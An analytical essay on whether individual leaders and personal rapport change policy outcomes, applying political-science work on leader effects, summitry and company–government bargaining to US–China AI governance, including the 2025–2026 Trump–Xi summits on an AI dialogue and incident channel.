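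### Trump's first term as a test

Jervis expected Trump's first term to be informative because Trump's stated views were so unlike those of earlier presidents. In *The Trump Experiment Revisited* (2021), he judged the results mixed. Trump imposed tariffs on allies as well as on China, and restricted immigration, against the wishes of business groups that most theories expect to prevail. Jervis thought it would be hard to argue that a Hillary Clinton administration would have done the same. But many voters wanted these policies, and even Clinton had felt the need to renounce her earlier support for free trade.

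Jervis expected Trump to have the greatest effect where he cared most, had appointed people who agreed with him, and could rely on sympathetic agencies. It also helped if he could act alone. He could leave the World Health Organization with a signature, and weaken the World Trade Organization by refusing to approve appointments to its dispute panels. Better relations with Russia would have required sustained work by officials, most of whom disagreed with him, and the cooperation of Vladimir Putin.

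Procedures can affect how often a leader gets involved. The Iran nuclear agreement required the president to sign sanctions waivers every six months, and some observers speculated that Trump might have stayed in the agreement if he had not had to keep signing them. An AI policy that needs repeated presidential approval could similarly depend on one person's views.

Trump could change a policy without getting the result he wanted. He opened negotiations with North Korea by holding a summit, which Jervis believed no previous president would have done, but little came of it because North Korea had its own interests and considerable power. His tariffs raised the price of Chinese goods but did not change how China organised its economy.

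### Leader filtration

In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, Gautam Mukunda developed a two-stage theory of leader filtration. First, screening usually leaves only similar candidates. Second, if someone very different gets through, their effect depends on how much the organisation and the outside world constrain them.

In Fortune's *Do presidents need experience?* (2012), Mukunda describes how General Electric used to evaluate managers for 20 to 25 years before choosing a chief executive from five finalists, who by then were unlikely to differ much. Someone who skips such screening may be much better or much worse than the usual candidate, because the process tends to exclude both extremes.

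Mukunda tested the theory on 40 US presidents. He counted presidents as filtered if they had spent at least eight years in public posts such as senator or governor, according to WilmingtonBiz. KASU's *Decision Time* reports that 19 of the 40 were unfiltered. As Mukunda predicted, unfiltered presidents were overrepresented among both the best and the worst in historians' rankings.

He also studied five leaders in detail. In his view, Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as his rivals would have done. He thinks Abraham Lincoln, who was unfiltered, made radically different decisions from those the likely alternative presidents would have made. When Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, disagreed with his potential replacements about Germany, British policy followed the replacements' preferences.

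Some of these judgements are debatable. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (2012), Fortune's review of Mukunda's later book, questioned his description of Jefferson's role in the Louisiana Purchase as "minimal". Mukunda also classifies Churchill as unfiltered, though Churchill had been in Parliament for most of the previous 40 years and had served as Chancellor of the Exchequer. That classification is defensible, because his party's leaders had kept him out of government for most of the 1930s. But it relies more on judgement than on a count of years, and anyone making that judgement already knows how Churchill turned out.

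A more serious objection is that unfiltered leaders may come to power in unusual times. In Bakadesuyo's *Extended Interview*, Mukunda recommends them for companies close to bankruptcy and countries losing a war. If desperate organisations do choose unfiltered leaders, more of these leaders will end in triumph or disaster, partly because their situations were already extreme. In *Studying Leaders and Elites*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020) consider selection effects a major problem for research on leaders' backgrounds in general.

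Mukunda's evidence from outside democratic politics does not solve this problem. He examined eight dictators, military leaders, businesspeople and scientists, and classified them all as unfiltered. But he chose people whom others already considered highly consequential. A better test would include unfiltered leaders who changed very little. The presidential rankings therefore remain weak evidence that unfiltered leaders cause extreme results.

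### Presidents, founders and officials

Joe Biden is the most filtered president in US history by Mukunda's measure. Before becoming president, he had spent 44 years as a senator or vice-president, 20 more than the two presidents tied for second (Mukunda's summary in Next Big Idea Club's *Picking Presidents*). Trump had held no public office before 2017, and only the presidency before 2025, so he was unfiltered both times. But by his second victory, his party and the voters had watched him govern for four years, so Jervis's argument that voters select the policies along with the leader is stronger for the second term.

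Mukunda regards Tim Cook of Apple as a filtered chief executive, and outside hires and heirs as unfiltered. Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Sundar Pichai at Google also rose within their companies. Jensen Huang at Nvidia, Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic helped found theirs, so they did not go through the long internal screening that Cook did. But investors also screen founders when deciding who will get the billions of dollars needed to train large models. If investors prefer ambitious people who expect AI to advance quickly, AI founders may differ a great deal from ordinary managers but much less from each other.

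Founders can also face strong constraints. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. The staff may have acted out of personal loyalty to Altman or to protect the value of their shares.

Appointed AI officials often have to satisfy only the person who appoints them. For his second term, Trump chose David Sacks, a technology investor without a career in government, as his adviser on AI. If Sacks had declined, Trump would probably have looked for someone with similar views, so part of any effect Sacks had was due to Trump. Officials have more influence of their own when the president pays little attention or appoints people who disagree with him, as Trump often did in his first term.

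### How the conditions apply to AI

AI governance meets many of the conditions that favour individuals. A few companies build the most advanced models, and the US executive branch controls chip exports. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so presidents have relied heavily on executive orders, which their successors can revoke without Congress. The technology also changes faster than legislatures usually act. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers were still working out how to regulate general-purpose models two years later.

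The pressures on decision-makers often conflict. Selling chips to China earns money for American companies and may keep Chinese customers dependent on them, but it may also strengthen a military rival. A president can find respectable advisers on either side.

Individual legislators also have some influence. Krcmaric and colleagues argue that personal background may matter a great deal when politicians have autonomy, as in proposing bills, but little when they are severely constrained, as in roll-call votes. One senator's interest in AI may therefore determine what a bill contains without changing how many colleagues support it.

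Competition and the cost of AI limit how much individuals can change. A chief executive who decides to pause development cannot make rivals do the same, and may lose customers, staff and investment. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, but they needed the same kinds of chips and similarly large sums of money. They raised billions of dollars, including from Amazon and Google, and competed with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

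Governments have similar limits. A president can approve a chip sale in an afternoon but cannot make China buy the chips or quickly build factories to make more.

### Using the four case tests

We need the dates of the meeting and the decision, and of any earlier drafts, applications or statements that pointed to the same decision. For example, the Islamic State lost its territory in Iraq and Syria under Trump, but Jervis notes that the military was essentially carrying out plans developed under Obama.

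The best comparison for a chip company with access to the president is one that lacked such access but applied to sell a similar chip at the same time. The same method can compare leaders. Saddam Hussein and Syria's Hafez al-Asad both feared American pressure as Soviet power collapsed. Saddam invaded Kuwait, while Asad joined the coalition against him. Byman and Pollack attribute this largely to Saddam's recklessness and Asad's caution, but Iraq also had severe economic problems after its war with Iran.

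Comparing successive leaders has a similar weakness. Saunders (2009) argues that US presidents have approached the same conflicts differently. But H-Diplo/ISSF's *Leaders at War* points out that by 1965 Lyndon Johnson faced different choices in Vietnam from those John F. Kennedy had faced in 1963.

**Substitution.** According to Dawisha, Harvey's study of a possible Gore presidency considered Gore's personality and outlook and the views of his likely advisers. To test whether a relationship mattered, we can instead keep both people in their posts and ask what they would have agreed to if they had been strangers.

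Levy (2015) gives rules for making such comparisons less arbitrary in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. The imagined change should be small and plausible, the predictions should be short-term, and the analysis should consider whether other people's reactions would have brought events back to their original course. For example, if another president had refused a chip licence, the company might have designed a weaker chip that met the rules, and similar sales might have begun six months later. Levy also recommends testing each counterfactual against competing ones, since people often choose the version that suits their argument.

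**Persistence.** If a result outlasts the relationship, we still need to know why it lasted. Before the First World War, German industrialists and naval officers campaigned for a larger fleet, which made it difficult for Germany to back down from its rivalry with Britain. Byman and Pollack point out that this coalition formed only after Wilhelm II had decided to expand the navy. An AI policy could likewise outlast the president who adopted it because companies had made investments based on it.

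These tests support a personal explanation only if the evidence would be less likely were that explanation false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive meets the president before 95% of the decisions that depend on their relationship and before 80% of those that would have gone the same way anyway. If both explanations seemed equally likely at first, learning that the two met raises the probability of the personal explanation from 50% to only 54%. If the government also refused a similar company without access, which would happen 60% of the time if the relationship mattered and 20% if it did not, the probability rises to 78%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent.

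### Famous cases and insider accounts

Historians and journalists tend to choose cases in which an individual seems to have made a difference. Byman and Pollack acknowledge that some reckless leaders may never have gone to war, so the public never learned that they were reckless. Similarly, a dinner between a president and a chief executive attracts attention if the company gets a licence the following week. To judge whether access matters, we also need to count the dinners that were not followed by a licence and the licences that companies obtained without a dinner.

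Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more inevitable than it did beforehand. Levy cites evidence that considering alternative outcomes reduces this hindsight bias. The bias makes personal explanations seem less plausible, so removing it may make some leaders look more important.

People involved in a decision know things that outsiders do not, but they often have reasons to exaggerate or minimise their own role. Tierney (2024) argues that leaders claim credit for good outcomes and blame outside forces for costly ones. The story that Trump nearly left NATO, for example, comes from his former national security adviser John Bolton, who said that he and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had to work to dissuade Trump. Jervis accepts the story only if Bolton is telling the truth.

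Evidence about personal power in AI policy is even thinner. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Most felt able to change their organisations, especially during upheavals, which fits the idea that individuals matter more during fast change. But a senator reported having little influence over the people he worked with, and a public servant declined to answer most questions. The study is small and measures how powerful people feel, not whether they changed any decisions.

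AI executives and officials have particular reasons to shape these accounts. A chief executive may want investors to believe that he or she can influence the president, while an official may want to deny that a company received special treatment. Emails, drafts and licence applications written before the decision are usually better evidence than interviews given afterwards. An admission that harms the speaker's interests also deserves more weight than a claim of success.

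## Does personal rapport change what states agree?

Leaders often credit agreements to friendship, but their accounts need checking, as any insider's account does. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and told him their countries would stay free of problems while the two of them remained in power. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day.

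Researchers have suggested several ways in which rapport could lead two leaders to an agreement that strangers in their posts would not have reached.

### How rapport could work

A signed agreement doesn't show whether a government intends to keep it. In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Marcus Holmes (2018) argues that this is easier to judge in person. People unconsciously simulate the movements and expressions of whoever is in front of them, and Holmes thinks leaders use this ability to work out what a counterpart intends. Letters and ambassadors' reports lose most of the tone and timing that leaders need to do this. He relies partly on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it watches another animal do so.

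The neuroscience does not fully support the theory, because recognising that someone is about to pick up a cup is much easier than judging whether that person will dismantle missiles in three years' time. People are also poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from experiments with more than 24,000 participants in total, who were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones.

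By these figures, a good impression should change a leader's mind very little. If a president thinks there is a 60% chance that a counterpart is sincere and leaves a meeting convinced, the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found would justify raising that estimate to only about 63%. Holmes could fairly reply that most of these experiments used strangers and short recordings, while a summit lasts for hours and the participants prepare for weeks, but nobody has shown that heads of government judge sincerity much better.

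Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that repeated meetings can help two hostile leaders understand how threatening their own side looks to the other. If a bond forms, they may stop calculating the risk of betrayal and interpret ambiguous moves charitably. This differs from cooperation that depends on inspectors to catch any cheating.

One of Wheeler's cases also shows a limit of personal rapport. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and they signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. Within three months, India was fighting Pakistani troops who had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir. The Pakistani army had planned the operation, and people still dispute how much Sharif knew. Vajpayee may have judged Sharif correctly but misjudged what Pakistan would do, because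 Sharif lacked the power to keep his promises.

Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo make a more cautious claim in *The Personal Touch* (2012). Scholars of bargaining usually expect leaders to look for costly signals, which are actions an insincere government would be unwilling to take, such as withdrawing troops. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders also treat a counterpart's manner as evidence of sincerity, because they assume emotion is hard to fake. Their argument applies whether or not these impressions are accurate. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo compared leaders with their own intelligence agencies and found that leaders gave more weight to personal impressions, while the agencies gave more weight to the adversary's military forces. A meeting can therefore change policy even when the rest of the government learns nothing new from it.

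Whether it does depends on how close the decision already was. Let b be the benefit of an agreement that the other side keeps, c the cost of one it breaks, and p the probability that it is sincere. Signing is worthwhile if:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a state would lose three times as much from a broken agreement as it would gain from a kept one, its leader should sign only if they think the other side is more than 75% likely to comply. A leader whose estimate rises from 60% to 80% after a meeting will now sign. A leader whose estimate rises from 20% to 40% still won't, and one who started at 90% would have signed without the meeting.

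Some pairs of leaders never get on, however often they meet. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2020) try to explain this using the work of the sociologist Randall Collins, who thought that bonds form when people are physically together, exclude outsiders, focus on the same thing and share a mood. On this account, the encounter matters more than the two personalities, and an hour's walk with only interpreters may build a stronger bond than a day across a table with 20 aides. Bonding could make leaders readier to take each other's calls and meet again, but it gives neither of them a reason to want a different agreement.

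### Negotiation experiments

Outside the laboratory, the effect of rapport is hard to separate from the effect of the interests that brought people together. Experimenters can give every pair the same interests and vary only the contact between them.

In *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically Mediated Negotiations* (Moore, Kurtzberg, Thompson and Morris, 1999), students at two American business schools negotiated in pairs by email. Some pairs first exchanged photographs and personal details. About 6% of these pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with about 29% of the pairs that skipped this step.

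In *Rapport in Conflict Resolution*, Drolet and Morris (2000) tested whether seeing each other helps negotiators cooperate. Pairs bargained over how to end a simulated strike, standing face to face or side by side, where they could hear but not see each other. The face-to-face pairs tended to settle earlier and so gained more between them. In a second experiment, strangers talked in person or by telephone, then went to separate rooms to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Those who had met in person cooperated more often, and their rapport statistically accounted for the difference.

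The largest effect comes from *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces* (Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky, 2008). About 30 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. No price would satisfy both sides, because the seller needed more money than the buyer could pay. They could reach a deal only by discovering that the seller would need a job later and the buyer would need managers. The experimenters told some buyers to discreetly copy the seller's posture and gestures. Of those pairs, 67% reached a deal, compared with 12.5% of the others. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the sample is too small to establish its true size.

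In each of these bargaining tasks, a deal that suited both sides existed from the start. Rapport helped people find it, sometimes by getting them to talk about matters beyond the price, but it did not create a bargaining range where none existed. The copying experiment should also worry anyone who relies on rapport, because the sellers trusted buyers who had been told to copy them.

*The Communication Orientation Model* (Swaab et al., 2012) combined many such studies and found that seeing and hearing each other improved results when people began with a neutral attitude, made little difference when they were already cooperative, and made results worse when they were hostile. Rival governments may belong in any of these groups. The effect on governments is probably smaller because, unlike students in an experiment, they have a parliament, army or voters to satisfy.

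### Reagan and Gorbachev

The friendship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev is the best-known case for rapport. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, and spent part of the first day talking by a fire with only their interpreters. They reached no arms agreement, but they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and arranged to meet again. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Although they had spent many hours together by then, the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

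Progress came four months later, without another meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He then accepted terms close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981, before Gorbachev came to power.

Soviet weakness could explain much of this. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth point out that Soviet growth had been slowing for years while the military took a far larger share of output than in the United States. The country was also cut off from the international production networks that were making Western industry more advanced. They conclude that most of the people who could plausibly have led the Soviet Union would have had to reduce the burden of the rivalry. In 1986, Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the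 Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country would lose a new arms race.

Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that decline did not make this response inevitable. Other Soviet leaders saw the same figures and wanted discipline at home and firmness abroad. Gorbachev's two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced most of the same problems without making comparable concessions, although both were ill and neither held office for much more than a year. English seems right about the pace and terms of the Soviet retreat. Economic weakness made some retreat likely, but a more conservative general secretary could have delayed it for years.

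That argument supports a leader effect, since it concerns Gorbachev himself rather than his rapport with Reagan. The evidence for a relationship effect is on the American side. Reagan became convinced that Gorbachev was sincere while the Central Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon still doubted it. When George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, he paused the talks for a review that lasted months, even though he had met Gorbachev and had better evidence of Soviet intentions than Reagan had in 1987, because Gorbachev had just announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Without Reagan's impression of Gorbachev, the United States might have moved more slowly.

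Reagan's own beliefs account for some of this. He had called for better relations in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, and he hated nuclear weapons regardless of who led the Soviet Union. The meetings probably sped up the treaty and made Reagan more willing to defend it against critics in his own party. They are much less likely to have caused the Soviet retreat. The treaty long outlasted both men's time in office, staying in force until the United States withdrew in 2019.

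### When meetings mislead

Officials usually prepare a summit for months and settle most of the text before the leaders arrive. If the preparations go badly, they often postpone the meeting. Agreements therefore tend to follow summits even when the conversation between the leaders adds nothing. Friendship between the leaders may also result from the agreement, since it is easier to like somebody who has just made a concession. The Reykjavik summit is informative because officials had prepared so little of it. The two leaders went much further than their advisers expected and still failed to agree.

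Confident impressions can also be badly wrong. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain flew to Germany to discuss Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler broke the resulting agreement within six months by occupying Prague.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo study Chamberlain alongside Reagan. Both leaders treated a personal impression as evidence of sincerity, and neither could have told from the strength of the impression whether it was accurate. Chamberlain also badly wanted to avoid war, which gave him a reason to believe Hitler. Reagan had some protection if he had misjudged Gorbachev's character, because the INF Treaty let American inspectors visit Soviet missile sites.

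### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi had known each other since 2011, when both were vice-presidents. By Biden's presidency they showed little public warmth. In November 2023 they met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. A few hours later Biden told reporters that he still considered Xi a dictator. The officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no agreement.

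In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It had no legal force, no means of verification and no definition of human control. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. China and the United States probably gave up little, since neither seemed to want a machine to decide when to launch. Still, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly accepted a limit on the military use of AI, and they did so with little sign of friendship.

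### Trump and Xi in Washington

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week before the Beijing visit, that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi then agreed to hold one, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described relations after the visit as "anchored by presidential engagement" and counted two meetings, five phone calls and many letters since Trump returned to office.

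Xi came to Washington in September. Trump spoke of "a truly great friendship" that had begun with his first election in 2016 (The New Indian Express, *Trump hails 'great friendship'*, 2026). The visit included flyovers, a state dinner, tea in the White House and a tour of the National Archives. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom judged it heavy on symbolism and light on substance (*Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, 2026).

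The American government published its account of the results in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese government's account appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts agree on the main points about AI but differ in wording and on several trade issues.

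| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" throughout, with no mention of an agreed new term |
| Dialogue | A US-China SI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026 | A China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026 |
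| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Tariffs | Better terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction | A reciprocal reduction covering $30 billion |
| Rare earths | Continuing work on American concerns about shortages | Not listed |
| Coal | Chinese plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not listed |

The new name shows that an apparent personal concession can have little substance. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xi may have agreed to the term in conversation, but it does not appear in China's official list, and adopting it would not have required either country to change how it builds or uses AI.

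The incident channel could be more useful. If an AI system attacked a power grid, for example, a quick warning might stop the victim from blaming the other government. But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration was also wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

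The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. On trade, the two leaders extended their truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. They also left the planned agreement on military crisis communications for later, and China's statement on it contained few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

### After the Washington summit

About six weeks later the channel was apparently still unfinished. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had said in a speech that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the report matches the plans Washington and Beijing had announced. There is no public sign that either government has used the channel or that they have agreed on what counts as an incident. It is also unclear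 whether the dialogue promised for November took place separately from the leaders' next meeting.

That meeting, in Shenzhen, lasted about an hour. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and they hugged beside the aircraft. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans need to be involved in any major military action using AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

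If that account is right, Trump and Xi went further than Biden and Xi did in Lima, because most military uses of AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But the agreement looks less firm. The two governments published matching wording in 2024, while the 2026 commitment rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer. The word "major" is also vague enough that a government could let software choose hundreds of targets after a human approved the operation, and still say it had kept its commitment.

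Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week. China was buying the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made few of its other promised farm purchases, and it still exported far fewer rare earths than before the trade war escalated in 2025. Its statement on the Shenzhen meeting did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the trade truce (AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)).

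### Applying the four tests

On AI, the relationship between Trump and Xi seems to have produced a great deal of atmosphere and some access, but little substance.

The timing is the first reason to doubt that rapport between Trump and Xi produced the incident channel, because plans for it preceded their conversation over tea. Officials held the first AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before the Washington summit, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent focused on the channel at those talks, and US officials announced plans for it before the leaders sat down, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

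The leaders' earlier decision in Beijing may have mattered more, because they can tell officials to start talking and a summit gives those officials a deadline. However, the two governments had been considering a dialogue before Trump flew to Beijing. The meetings may have sped up the work by some months, but the idea doesn't seem to have come from them.

Comparisons also suggest that rapport plays a modest role. Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks and to the nuclear statement when relations between them were cool. Rivals can also want a crisis channel because they distrust each other. John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met only once as leaders, in Vienna in 1961, and the meeting went badly. Two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they set up the first direct line between Washington and Moscow.

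If Trump and Xi have been friends since 2016, their friendship lasted through Trump's first trade war, his restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei and the tariffs of more than 100% that he imposed in April 2025. Waltz's objection about human nature also applies here, because a constant friendship cannot explain why relations later improved. China's restrictions on rare-earth exports are a better explanation, since they gave Trump a strong reason to seek a truce, whatever he thought of Xi.

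It is harder to judge what would have happened with different people. Trump likes summits and has publicly praised many powerful leaders, so he would probably have sought a friendly meeting with any Chinese president who controlled rare earths, even one he had never met before 2025. That suggests Trump's personality and beliefs mattered more than his relationship with Xi. Officials on both sides would still have had reasons to avoid a crisis over AI.

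By contrast, it is fairly plausible that replacing Trump would have changed how often the leaders met. Kamala Harris, who lost to him in 2024, would probably have continued the AI talks that Biden's officials had begun, but might have met Xi less often. A Republican president who was more hostile to China might have refused to invite Xi at all. Biden met Xi in person three times in four years as president, while Trump met him four times in just over a year. Some of that difference comes from circumstances, since the two countries had a trade truce to renew and were hosting the year's two main economic summits.

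Access has some value even without an agreement. Leaders who speak often can correct a misunderstanding before their governments act on it, though crises averted this way rarely appear in official statements. A friendship may also discourage a president from adopting restrictions that outsiders never learn were considered. The evidence for these effects is weak, and good relations did not prevent every restriction, as the November chip rule shows.

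Access may also benefit one side more than the other. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by AsiaOne, thinks Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, Trump received the ceremonies while Xi gained time to develop Chinese chips. AsiaOne also quotes a former Chinese diplomat, Shen Weizhong, who says Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. That leaves Beijing with something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher, and suggests that Xi, despite his warmth, did not rely on Trump's goodwill.

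It is too early to tell whether the results will last, because Trump and Xi are both still in power. The earlier Geneva talks stopped after one session, and the two governments did not resume an official AI dialogue until 2026. But the idea of human control carried over from Biden's meeting with Xi to Trump's, which suggests that it serves both countries' interests whoever is US president.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that personal diplomacy was important, but that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI channel would be a good example of this if the two governments decided who must answer it and which incidents they must report. Until they do, a warning sent when the two presidents are on bad terms may go unanswered.

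## How do companies and states bargain, and what is personal access worth?

Warm relations between Trump and Xi did little to change what their governments would accept. An official's goodwill may be worth more to a company, which often needs a licence or contract that only the government can give. A simple bargaining model helps show what goodwill can change.

### Sharing the surplus

Suppose a government and an AI company are negotiating a deal worth 100 to the two of them together. Each has a walk-away value, which is what it would get without the deal. The company could earn 30 from other customers, and the government could get 40 from its next-best supplier. The surplus is what the deal adds:

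surplus = 100 − 30 − 40 = 30

The company gets its walk-away value plus a share of the surplus. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the company gets 30 + 15 = 45 and the government gets the other 55. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that an equal split follows from a few conditions, including that the two sides differ only in their walk-away values.

The company won't accept less than 30, and the government won't let it have more than 60. Structural forces mostly set this range. Within it, an official who likes the chief executive might let the company have 55, while a tougher one might hold it to 35.

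If signing would make the official 35 worse off, because the chief executive has insulted him or his supporters hate the company, the surplus falls to −5. There is then no deal, although the government and the company would together have gained 30 from one.

| Situation | Surplus | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deal worth 100, no personal cost | 30 | 45 |
| Deal worth 100, signing costs the official 35 | −5 | 30 (no deal) |
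| Deal worth 200, no personal cost | 130 | 95 |
| Deal worth 200, signing costs the official 35 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Deal worth 100, company spends 5 on a gesture that cuts the official's cost from 35 to 15 | 10 | 35 |

Personal hostility therefore matters most when the bargaining range is narrow. In the larger deal, the company loses 17.5 because of the same dislike, but the two sides still agree. Whether a quarrel prevents a deal depends on how much both sides would lose without the deal, as well as how much they dislike each other.

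The last row explains why companies spend money to please politicians. *Corporate America's Trump bet at risk as Democrats threaten probes* (Hoffman, 2026) describes how chief executives in 2025 promised to invest trillions of dollars in America, put Trump's allies on their boards and took gilded gifts to the White House. Such gestures make sense if they reduce the official's cost of signing by more than they cost the company.

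The model leaves out the fact that walk-away values depend partly on beliefs. A president who thinks a chip sale would strengthen China's army will put a higher value on refusing it than one who thinks China will soon make the chips anyway. A change of president can therefore move the ends of the range as well as the split within it. Deals can also fail without hostility if each side overestimates how badly the other needs one.

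### The power of business

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in market democracies. Companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials therefore avoid policies that would frighten investors, often without being asked. In the model, fear of losing investment lowers the government's walk-away value. If that value drops from 40 to 20, the company's payoff rises from 45 to 55, even if the company does no lobbying.

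Lindblom's argument helps explain why governments of different parties compete for data centres. It is less useful for explaining why one company does better than another, or what happens when companies want opposite things. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls, so no export policy can reassure both.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon observed that governments offer oil and mining companies generous terms to attract them. Once a company has dug a mine, it cannot move it, and local officials have begun to learn the business, so the government demands higher taxes or part of the ownership. Vernon called this loss of bargaining power the obsolescing bargain. For example, if a project is worth 100, each side might get its walk-away value plus half of what remains. If the company's walk-away value then falls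 from 30 to 5 after it invests, and the government's rises from 40 to 50, the company's payoff falls from 45 to 27.5.

The owner of an AI data centre, like the owner of a mine, cannot move the buildings and power lines, but the chips inside become outdated within a few years and the host country needs somebody to supply new ones. When Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in the 1980s, he found little sign that companies with fast-changing technology lost their bargaining power. A Gulf state with an American-built data centre can charge more for land and electricity, but if it charges too much it may not get the next generation of chips.

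More recent work looks at technology platforms, whose power comes partly from their users. Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that consumers who depend on a platform will side with it against regulators. In 2015, for example, New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber changed its app to show customers how long they might have to wait under the limit, and the city dropped the plan. Three years later, the city adopted a limit. Culpepper and Thelen think this kind of power weakens when people start to think about an issue as citizens, not just customers. People who use a chatbot daily may also defend it, but they can switch to another one in minutes, so their loyalty may protect the industry more than any single company.

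### Who needs whom in AI?

A company's leverage depends largely on how easily the government could replace it. Nvidia's best chips have had few close substitutes. AI models are easier to replace, because several American companies offer models of similar quality. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the government's walk-away value might rise from 40 to 65, which would shrink the surplus to 5, small enough that even mild dislike could end the deal.

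Competition between AI developers can make personalities matter more to an individual company but less to the country. A president who quarrels with one developer can easily buy from another. The excluded company may lose a great deal if government work was a large part of its business, but if it has many private customers, it can also refuse terms it dislikes. In the disputes that Anthropic and OpenAI have had with officials, neither side may need a particular contract very much.

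Governments have more leverage when they can affect a company's business beyond the contract itself. A government can discourage other customers from buying from the company or refuse it export licences, which reduces what the company would have if it walked away from a deal. If that value falls from 30 to 10, the company will accept a deal worth 20 that it would previously have rejected. Courts limit such threats, though a lawsuit can take longer than the company can afford to wait.

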